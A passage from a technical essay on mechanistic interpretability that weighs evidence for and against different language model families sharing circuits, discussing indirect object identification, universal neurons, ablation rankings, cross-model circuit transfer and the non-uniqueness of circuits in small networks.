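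Steering vectors offer a causal test. McCann built vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers on one Pythia seed, then added each to other seeds without rotating it. They disturbed the outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original seed, which is consistent with the seeds having unrelated coordinate frames. A more telling experiment would be to rotate each vector first and check whether it then has its intended effect, which the essay lists as a prediction.

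The strongest evidence against a pure rotation comes from the toy model. McCann aligned each seed to a reference seed as well as he could, replaced each of ten components with its average output, and measured how well the damage in one seed predicted the damage in the other. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, far below the 0.99 threshold he had set in advance. A rotation can't explain this shortfall, although McCann treats it as a reason to look for one. If one model were an exact rotated copy of another, replacing the same head with its average output would change both models' outputs equally, because the choice of axes doesn't affect how much a head contributes. Wrongly paired heads could account for some of the shortfall. Otherwise, components contribute different amounts in different seeds, even though the seeds do the task almost equally well and their activations largely line up after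 a rotation.

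## The case that model families build different circuits

Rotating the residual stream doesn't change which tokens each attention head attends to or what value each MLP neuron takes on a given input. The other changes that preserve a model's function don't alter which inputs a part responds to either. So if two models were the same network written in different coordinates, a researcher could pair their heads and neurons so that both members of each pair responded to the same text and mattered equally for the output.

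When researchers trace circuits part by part in models from different families, the parts don't match up. The relevant information appears in different layers, more parts carry it in one model than in another, and the parts that matter most attend to different words. Some researchers conclude that each family builds its own circuits. This conclusion is compatible with two models having matching subspaces, since both might represent which name a sentence repeats but compute or use that information differently.

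### Numerical comparison

Bhardia and colleagues (2026) studied how models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters identify the larger of two numbers. They found consistent, localised heads within the Qwen family, while in other families the signal appeared earlier and across more of the network. A rotation can't move a signal to an earlier layer or spread one head's computation across several. But a model could carry out the same comparison earlier, or with more heads, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the families use different algorithms.

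*Beyond Patching* (2026) compares two small models with the same number of layers and heads, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. Two attention heads did most of the computation for greater-than tasks in GPT-2 Small, while in Pythia-160M it was spread across five heads in layers 5, 7 and 8 and an MLP component in the last two layers. That component affected subject–verb agreement about as much as it affected comparison, so the paper interprets it as shared by both tasks. The paper found no such component in GPT-2 Small and calls this the largest qualitative difference between the two models.

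However, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had earlier given a different account of GPT-2 Small. They used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. They found that attention heads bring the starting year to the end of the prompt, where late MLPs raise the probability of larger numbers. If two methods give different answers about whether MLPs matter in the same model, then a difference between two models found with one method could come partly from the method.

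### The circuit for indirect object identification

The standard example of a traced circuit is the one GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to predict "Mary" rather than the repeated name "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this circuit backwards from the output. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Induction heads detect the same thing less directly, using information that previous-token heads have moved one position along. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" and change the queries of the name-mover heads, which stops those heads from attending to "John". The name-mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

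The circuit also has negative name-movers, which make the right answer less likely, and backup name-movers, which take over if a researcher removes the regular ones.

Merullo and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2 Medium has largely the same circuit and reuses much of it for another task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found this consistency in Pythia models. Each result concerns a single model family, so both fit the view that each family has its own circuits.

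*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different datasets. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 alternative MLPs and sends each token through eight of them. Xu tested all three models on indirect object identification and three other tasks, for a total of twelve task-model combinations.

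The procedure has three steps. The first scores how many directions each head's output uses. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the table of a head's outputs, its participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

A head whose output varies equally along five directions scores 5. Xu adds up these scores over training to find heads that do any kind of specialised work. In the second step, Xu screens for heads with a particular attention pattern. The name-mover screen, for example, divides a head's attention from the last position to "Mary" by its attention to whichever "John" it attends to more. The S-inhibition screen selects for the opposite preference, and the previous-token screen selects heads that attend to the preceding token at least 100 times as strongly as a baseline.

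In the third step, Xu replaces the outputs of the selected heads with their averages and measures the change in accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model's top prediction is correct. As a control, Xu does the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
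| Previous-token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The heads whose removal hurts most are previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name-movers in OLMoE. Over ten random draws, the control for OLMo's S-inhibition heads caused an average drop of 6.6 points, and the control for OLMoE's name-movers caused an average drop of 0.5. Based on earlier work, Xu treats name-movers as the leading type in GPT-2 Small, so OLMoE matches GPT-2 Small and the four models have three different leading types. Xu did not trace GPT-2 Small because it failed the task in Xu's test, ranking the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts. That result is hard to reconcile with the analysis by Wang and colleagues, which depends on the model preferring the right name.

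### What the removals show

An ablation measures how much a model's performance drops without a component, but a component can contribute to a task even if removing it causes no drop. Removing the name-movers from Pythia raised accuracy slightly, and Xu concludes that these heads correlate with the answer without causing it. But removing them together with the S-inhibition heads cut accuracy by 53 points, 20 more than removing the S-inhibition heads alone. It also changed the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one from +4.00 to −0.47, so the model slightly preferred the wrong name. Pythia therefore has late heads of the kinds found in GPT-2, and they affect its answer. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 could explain why removing the name-movers alone did not reduce accuracy.

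The apparent difference between models also depends on the measure. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Accuracy is a poor guide to how OLMoE chooses between them, because on about 41% of prompts it ranked some other token, such as a function word or a punctuation mark, above both names. By logit difference, which Rai and colleagues recommend, S-inhibition heads matter a great deal in OLMoE as well.

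The study's best evidence for a real difference in mechanism is the result for Pythia's previous-token heads. In GPT-2's circuit, these heads matter because the induction heads use their output. In Pythia, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy by one point, while removing the previous-token heads lowered it by 82. Removing the same previous-token heads didn't lower Pythia's accuracy on the greater-than task at all, so the drop isn't due to general damage to the model. Pythia seems to use these heads for names by some route that the GPT-2 circuit doesn't include, and OLMo does slightly better when its previous-token heads are removed. However, the table with ten random draws leaves out the previous-token screen.

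Results on the other tasks also varied. On the greater-than task, removing five heads that attend to the starting decade lowered Pythia's accuracy by 69 points, while removing random heads did not lower it at all. Removing the corresponding heads in OLMo barely affected its accuracy, though it reduced the logit gap between valid and invalid years from 5 to about 3. When the task was to continue a sequence such as the days of the week, removing OLMo's leading heads lowered its accuracy by 81 points, but those heads were all in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered it by 58.

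The fourth task asks the model to recall which of two people lives in which city. Pythia got only 49% right. When Xu removed five heads that attend to the right city, Pythia's accuracy rose to 86%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, as many heads do by default, and they were apparently interfering with the task. A head can have an attention pattern that seems right for a task and still make the model worse at it.

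Xu writes that no two of the twelve combinations share a leading head type at a comparable effect size. But on the city task, previous-token heads lead in both OLMo (−32 points) and OLMoE (−38), with effects that look comparable. The models also differ in several ways at once, so the grid can't show whether architecture or training data causes the differences. Xu also had only one training run of each model. In a separate experiment with six seeds of a much smaller model, Xu found that different heads became induction heads in different seeds. If the leading head type also changes with the seed, some of the variety in the table doesn't come from differences between families.

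### Neurons that recur and neurons that don't

Neurons offer a stricter test than heads because a model's neurons cannot be rotated. If two networks were rotated copies of each other, every neuron in one would have a counterpart in the other whose activations correlate with its own at exactly 1.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such partners in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others. Even unrelated models will produce some high correlations when a researcher searches through thousands of neurons, so they repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons with a random matrix. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

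$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j\rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big),$$

where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixed one. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5.

In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed (about 1.3%). The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Neurons that passed tended to have counterparts in the models trained from each of the other seeds. Many had simple descriptions. Some fire on a particular letter, one fires when the previous token contains a comma, and one fires on medical text. Others have a recognisable effect, such as making the next token less likely to be a year or switching off an attention head.

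These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used the same five GPT-2 Small models at an earlier point in training and found 11.3% of neurons above 0.4, 5.7% above 0.5 and 2.4% above 0.6. Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the models' outputs far more than setting the others to zero. They report removing all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, but that would almost certainly have wrecked the outputs, so the comparison probably used a smaller set. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons have unusually large weights, so removing them would be more disruptive whether or not other models share them.

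Even at the loosest threshold, nearly nine in ten neurons have no close partner in another seed of the same model, so the seeds are not exact rotated copies of each other. This doesn't show that families differ, since these models have the same architecture and training data. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed, the smallest possible change, to estimate a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after larger changes. To support the claim about families, a comparison between families would have to find less agreement than they found between seeds.

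Recent work suggests that neurons are not arbitrary mixtures of concepts. This makes the low percentages harder to dismiss, because nobody would expect an arbitrary mixture in one model to recur in another. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on unrelated inputs about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

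Neurons also seem to be usable units for tracing circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and built a method for tracing circuits from neurons.

A neuron with a clear function in one model can have no counterpart in another if the two models divide the work among their neurons differently. Cammarata describes this in image-recognition networks of different sizes. A small network may have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. A test that pairs neurons one to one would find no good match for the general car neuron, even though the larger network's car neurons together respond to the same range of cars. Low recurrence therefore shows that models divide the work differently, not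 that they compute unrelated things.

Families also differ in how many neurons they use. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%.

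| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The rises look more different than they are because the families cover different ranges of model size. Each time model size doubles, the number of active neurons grows by a factor of about 1.6 in Gemma 3, 1.5 in Qwen3, 1.35 in OLMo and 1.2 in Granite. The families therefore still differ somewhat in how concentrated their computation is, but a count of active neurons doesn't show what those neurons compute.

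### One kind of algorithm, different choices

Small networks with known solutions show that models can agree on an algorithm in general terms and still differ by more than a change of coordinates. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained networks to combine two elements of a group, a set with a rule for combining its members. An example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A representation $\rho$ of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The networks they studied find the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiply them, and score each possible answer $c$ by the trace

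$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big).$$

When $c$ is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks generally used this method, but the representations they learned, and the order in which they learned them, varied between seeds. Gurnee and colleagues call this "mixed evidence" for universality.

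Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle and relabelling the numbers can turn one network's frequency into another's. Relabelling doesn't remove the differences for groups in general. For example, rearrangements of five objects have basic representations of dimension 1, 4, 5 and 6, and neither relabelling nor a change of coordinates can turn a 4-by-4 matrix representation into a 5-by-5 one. Two networks using these two representations would apply the same formula to different quantities. Whether they share a circuit depends on how much detail the definition of "circuit" includes.

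### Different parts, one shared subspace

Those who think models share a computation can reply that heads and neurons are the wrong units to compare. Suppose that in one model a single head writes a vector $v$ into the residual stream, and in another model two heads with the same attention pattern each write $v/2$. The stream ends up the same in both:

$$h+v=h+\tfrac{v}{2}+\tfrac{v}{2}.$$

Suppose one model uses a single attention head to write a signal, and another splits the same signal equally between two heads. Later layers receive the same input in both models. Removing the head from the first model erases the signal, but removing either head from the second leaves half of it, which may be enough for the right answer. A researcher who compares heads would report a concentrated circuit in the first model and a distributed one in the second.

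Some evidence suggests that models spread computations across attention heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weight matrices into simpler components and finds that no attention component lies entirely within one head. Most query and key components have some weight in every head of their layer. The paper treats this as weak evidence, because a component can have weight in a head without doing anything important there.

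Other studies find agreement between families when they describe models in less detail. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (2025) reports that models represent numbers with sinusoidal patterns that are largely equivalent across model sizes and families. Any difference between families on numerical comparison is therefore less likely to come from how they encode the numbers, though they could still compare them in different ways.

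*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts heads into three roles (splitting, transmission and fact retrieval) and finds all three in Qwen3, Llama and Mistral models. With one ordering of the prompt, Qwen3-8B had 66 splitting heads and 175 fact-retrieval heads, while the Llama model had 119 and 98. According to the paper, the families differ in how sharply ablations separate these heads from others. But the three roles cover about a third of all the heads in Qwen3-8B, and it would be surprising if another family lacked categories that broad.

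Schiffman extracted his two linked cores for indirect object identification from models other than Xu's three (Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE), so their results don't directly contradict each other. Extracting the subspaces from Xu's models would show whether the heads that Xu found to differ all act through similar subspaces.

A researcher could test this by removing each model's leading heads (previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo) and then restoring only the core subspace to its normal value at the end of the prompt. If both models recover, both sets of heads contribute to the answer through the core, and the models may differ only in which parts supply it. If Pythia still fails, its previous-token heads were doing something that the core doesn't capture.

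Even a full recovery would not show that the two subspaces contain the same variable. A model can avoid repeating "John" in at least two ways. It could record the name itself, or it could record that the second of the two names repeats. Schiffman's prompt pairs change both, because switching the repeated name from "John" to "Mary" also switches it from the second name to the first. To test which one a model records, a researcher could take the state at the repeated name from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and insert it into the same model's run on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer to both prompts is "Mary". If the state records the name, the model will still answer "Mary". If it records the position, the model will avoid the first name and answer "John".

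Two models that respond differently to this swap are using different variables, and no change of coordinates can make them the same. If they respond alike to this and many similar swaps, it looks more like their heads divide the same computation differently. Running the same tests on several seeds of each model would show whether models differ more between families than between seeds. The researcher would also have to check that the results don't depend on which of several possible circuits the method happens to find in a model.

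## The case that only the order of causal importance is shared

Two models can use different heads for a task and still go through similar stages. For example, given "The capital city of France is", both might identify the country, retrieve its capital and move the answer to the last word, and removing the retrieval stage might do the most damage in both. But one might retrieve the capital with two attention heads, and the other with nine heads and an MLP that write along unrelated directions. On an intermediate view, different model families share which kinds of parts matter most, the order of the stages and roughly how deep in the network each stage occurs, but not the individual parts or the axes.

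This view is weaker than the view that models are rotated copies of each other, because two stages can do the same job by different methods. It can still be tested, because if it is true, a researcher who knows the stages in one model should be able to predict which stage matters most in another model and where to look for it. Locations in models of different lengths can be compared by relative depth, which is a part's layer number divided by the total number of layers. Schiffman's two cores for indirect object identification fit the prediction, since they were at broadly similar relative depths in all six models.

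### Ranking the stages

To test this view, a researcher first needs a rule for finding each stage that works in any model. "The five heads that attend most strongly to the previous token" is such a rule, and "head 7 of layer 4" is not. The researcher then removes each stage in turn from both models, measures the drop in accuracy, ranks the drops within each model and correlates the ranks. For $n$ stages without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

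$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between stage $i$'s two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and random orders average 0.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Stage removed | Drop in model A | Drop in model B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the capital | 40 points | 30 points | 1 | 1 |
| Move the answer to the last word | 25 | 28 | 2 | 2 |
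| Identify the country | 10 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Track the previous token | 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Detect repeated words | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Only two neighbouring stages swap places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho=1-12/120=0.9$. Five stages can come in 120 orders. One of these matches model A exactly, and four others differ from it by one swap of neighbours, so a random order has a 5 in 120 chance (about 4%) of matching at least this well. With only three stages, even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six.

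Ranks leave out the sizes of the drops, which helps when two models start from different accuracies. But noise alone can make the order differ. Model B's top two stages differ by only two points and could easily swap places on a new set of prompts.

The correlation means little until we compare it with the correlation between different seeds of the same model, as with neurons, and with the correlation on unrelated tasks. If removing the same five stages causes the same order of damage in arithmetic, we learn little from that order about how either model recalls capitals.

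A rough version of this test on Xu's removals for indirect object identification goes against the shared-order view. The correlations are −0.4 between Pythia and OLMo, −1 between Pythia and OLMoE, and 0.4 between OLMo and OLMoE, but four head types are too few to settle the matter.

The test measures only how much each stage matters. To find out which stage feeds which, a researcher has to change an earlier stage and check whether a later one changes too.

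### When and where a type of head forms

Importance is only one respect in which mechanisms can match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five "axes of correspondence":

- Functional: the parts meet the same definition of what they do.
- Developmental: they form at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they sit at a similar absolute or relative depth.
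- Relational: they interact with other parts in similar ways.
- Configurational: they occupy corresponding regions of weight space or activation space.

Trott thinks two circuits probably need to match only on the functional axis to implement the same function. On the shared-order view, two circuits should match in function, relations and relative position, but not in configuration. Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's position can be informative because early layers might track more superficial relationships between words than later ones, although the head's number within its layer is arbitrary.

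Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. A head's score is the share of its attention that goes to the previous token, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first. In all four sizes, the highest-scoring head began to stand out after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The curves of the highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks.

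These correlations are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The shared starting point is better evidence.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, a difference of a sixth of the network's depth. Agreement between model sizes was also fairly low, though previous-token attention tended somewhat to peak in the middle layers.

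Trott didn't remove any heads, so the results show when a kind of head forms but not how much the model relies on it. They also come from a single family of models trained on the same data.

### A common ranking with different amounts

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code models from different families, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The comparison covered 58 constructs in the programming language Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports. For each construct, Wilam wrote one set of prompts that use it and another in which its keyword appears only in places like comments or variable names. A unit in a layer's MLP output counted as active if its value was above 0.5 or below −0.5. If $A$ is the set of units that the construct consistently activates, and $B$ the set that the bare keyword activates, the concept fraction is

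$$\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|},$$

the share of the construct's units that don't respond to the keyword alone. When Wilam ranked the constructs by this fraction, the two models' rankings correlated at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.

Wilam also measured how many of these construct-specific units each model uses for both languages, for seven pairs of equivalent constructs. The average overlap was 0.39 in DeepSeek and 0.20 in Qwen, but the pairs ranked similarly in both models. Iteration had the largest overlap in both, and module imports and function definitions had the smallest. The two rankings correlate at 0.79, which random orders would reach only about 2% of the time.

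The difference in amount may be partly due to the fixed cut-off of 0.5. If one model's activations are generally larger, more of its units will exceed it, whatever they compute. Rankings are less sensitive to this, so they are safer for comparing models.

Even the shared ranking may reflect the programming languages more than the models. Wilam finds that a construct's fraction depends heavily on how ambiguous its keyword is, and this is the same for both models. The ranking is also based on counts of active units, not on the effect of removing them. Wilam removed construct-specific units only for Qwen on Python. The removal had a clear effect for four constructs and a marginal effect for two, but for `break` it had no more effect than removing random units.

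The result for depth contradicts the shared-order view. For both programming languages, the concept fraction peaked about two-thirds of the way through Qwen (around layers 17 to 19 of 28) and about a fifth of the way through DeepSeek (around layers 6 to 7 of 32). A researcher who used relative depth to apply a finding from Qwen to DeepSeek would look in the wrong half of the network.

### Heads that matter for many tasks

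Some attention heads matter for much of what a model does. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for important heads by removing many random sets of heads and measuring the model's accuracy each time. They then estimated how much removing each head lowers accuracy, using a regression that sets most heads' effects to zero. This needed as few as 100 evaluations, whereas a search for the five most important heads that removes one head at a time needs 5,120.

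They found a few heads whose removal damaged several abilities at once, and called them "universal heads", meaning universal across tasks, not across models. All three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models they tested had such heads, always in the first two layers. Removing one second-layer head from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 81 points in mathematics and 63 in coding. Without it, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and in one coding test it answered every question with a function that checks for prime numbers.

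This fits the idea that the same kind of part matters at the same depth in two families. But the three Llama models aren't independent cases. All three universal heads in the 8B model have the same layer and head numbers as universal heads in the 1B model. Since head numbers are arbitrary, independent training would be very unlikely to produce this match. Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the 8B model, so the smaller models probably inherited these heads.

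By contrast, *Beyond Patching* finds important heads at different depths in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which have 12 layers each. It looks for parts whose gradients follow similar directions across paraphrases of a prompt, then checks which of them matter for most of twelve tasks. In GPT-2 Small, the heads that passed were in layers 0 to 2. In Pythia-160M, they were mostly in layers 9 and 10, and no head in the first five layers received any label.

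The evidence is much stronger for the GPT-2 heads than for the Pythia heads. Restricting the residual stream to the directions associated with GPT-2's set raised the score of the right answer on all twelve tasks. For Pythia's set, the largest gains were on two tasks about gendered pronouns, and a random set of 22 parts did better on both. Pythia's general-purpose heads may really be late in the network, or the method may have failed to find them.

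The similarities between tasks matched more closely across the two models. In both, the tasks fell into groups for comparing numbers, subject–verb agreement, factual recall and gendered pronouns. Only one task, naming a person's profession, was grouped differently in the two models. However, the match is partly due to the choice of tasks, because several are variants of one another, and any reasonable model would process two versions of "greater than" similarly.

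### Predicting one model's circuit from another's

If models share an order of importance, a researcher could score the components of a small model and use the scores to predict which components matter in a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this. They give each head and MLP block in the source model an importance score for a task. A learned matrix $W$ turns the list of source scores $s_S$ into scores for the target model, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes these into a mask with values between 0 and 1:

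$$m=\sigma(s_SW).$$

The mask controls how much of each target component's normal activation survives. Component $j$ receives

$$\tilde a_j=m_j\,a_j^{\text{clean}}+(1-m_j)\,a_j^{\text{corrupt}},$$

where the corrupted activation comes from a prompt with a different answer. Training adjusts $W$ to preserve the target's normal output while keeping as little as possible of the normal activations. It never uses a known target circuit. In the hardest version of the test, Shao and colleagues trained $W$ on five tasks and applied it to a sixth.

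A ranking's score is how much of the behaviour returns when only its top components are kept, averaged over circuit sizes. Rankings transferred from Llama 1B to Llama 3B averaged 0.44 on tasks left out of training, compared with 0.25 for random matrices and 0.38 for scoring the 3B model's components directly.

Matching components by type and relative depth alone scored 0.25 on every task, no better than random. Depth is therefore a poor guide to individual components. The important components could still sit at similar depths in the two models, because a researcher who knows the right layer still doesn't know which of its 24 heads matters. Shuffling the source scores before applying $W$ lowered the average to about 0.30, so roughly three-quarters of the gain over random depends on which source components had high scores.

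Transfer was much weaker for other pairs. The table gives results for a multiple-choice task, using the best training set-up. The last column shows how much of the gap between the random and direct scores the transfer covered.

| Source → target | Random | Transferred | Direct | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
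| Llama 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report higher recovery for the weak pairs, such as 28% for the first Qwen pair, because they divide the transferred score by the direct score without first subtracting a random matrix's score. The only pair that transfers well consists of two models pruned from the same parent. Each of the six pairs comes from a single model family, so the results don't show whether an order of importance transfers from Llama to Qwen.

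### An order that may hold for every task

The main objection to the shared-order view is that a common order may have little to do with the task. Every transformer has to process its input tokens before it can do anything else, so removing an early MLP could ruin any model on any task. The components of two models would then rank similarly even if the models solved the task differently.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found support for this in five models from three families (Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3). They used six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts. They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on every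 task.

Removing a task's own circuit did little more damage than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with another. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, belonged to all six circuits. Even the components found in only one of two circuits were mostly not specific to that circuit's task. Addition was the exception, since removing the components specific to its circuit lowered accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

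Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons. But the neurons that recurred across prompts made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical prompt, which left hardly any stable set to rank. Whole heads and MLP blocks recur reliably, but their importance varies much less with the task.

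Component scores also depend on the scoring method. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same model and prompt, the scores correlated at only 0.36 on average. A correlation of 0.4 between two families' scores would therefore be about as high as the correlation between two methods' scores for one model. The rank test avoids these approximate scores by removing the stages directly.

The overlap between circuits suggests another explanation for the transfer from Llama 1B to 3B. Five of Shao and colleagues' six tasks also appear in Li and Subramani's set. If the tasks rely on mostly the same components, a matrix trained on five tasks could succeed on the sixth by learning which components matter for all the tasks. Shuffling the source scores doesn't rule this out, because it destroys general information along with task-specific information. A better control would give the matrix the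 source model's scores for a different task. If the predictions stayed just as good, the transferred order would not be specific to the task.

However, some parts are specific to one ability. After setting aside the universal heads, Bair and colleagues removed the five most important heads for grade-school mathematics from each of six Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 23 to 61 points, while average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. This is compatible with Li and Subramani's result, because Bair and colleagues searched only attention heads, and most of the shared core in Llama 3.2 3B consists of MLP blocks. A model may combine general components that every task needs with a few specialised heads.

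The rank test therefore has to separate the two. One way is to subtract from each drop the average drop the same removal causes on unrelated tasks, and rank the remainders. In the invented example, suppose those averages are 38, 20, 4, 5 and 1 in model A, and 27, 26, 5, 2 and 1 in model B. The remainders are 2, 5, 6, 0 and 1 in A, and 3, 2, 1, 6 and 0 in B. Their ranks correlate at −0.4, so the original 0.9 came from an order that both models also show on unrelated tasks.

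Remainders this small are hard to measure. Li and Subramani used 200 test prompts per task, which gives an accuracy of 50% a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. An error that large could change the order of most of these stages. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.7 points.

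## The case that a circuit is not unique enough to compare

Sceptics doubt an assumption shared by all the views so far, that a model has one circuit for a task, which a researcher can trace and compare with another model's. Suppose GPT-2 and Pythia each contain ten different sets of parts, any one of which can complete "The capital city of France is". A tracing method returns one set from each model. If the two sets look different, the method may have picked different members of similar collections. If they look alike, the other nine sets in each model may still have nothing in common. Either way, a researcher would learn little about how the models compare.

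### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs is true. They ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

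They then tried to explain each of the 85 circuits by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron so that the gate's output always agreed with the neuron's activation. The average circuit had 535.8 such explanations, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, with a combined 159 different ways to match their steps to neurons.

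These explanations can contradict each other. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both", which includes the step "A and B". Another is "A without B, or B without A", which never computes "A and B".

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explained circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one explained circuit. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

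It is unclear what this implies for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so testing an explanation on them rules out very few alternatives, whereas an explanation of GPT-2 has to hold for thousands of prompts. Training on more tasks also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four logic gates at once, and a language model learns far more than four tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

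### Two nearly separate subgraphs of GPT-2

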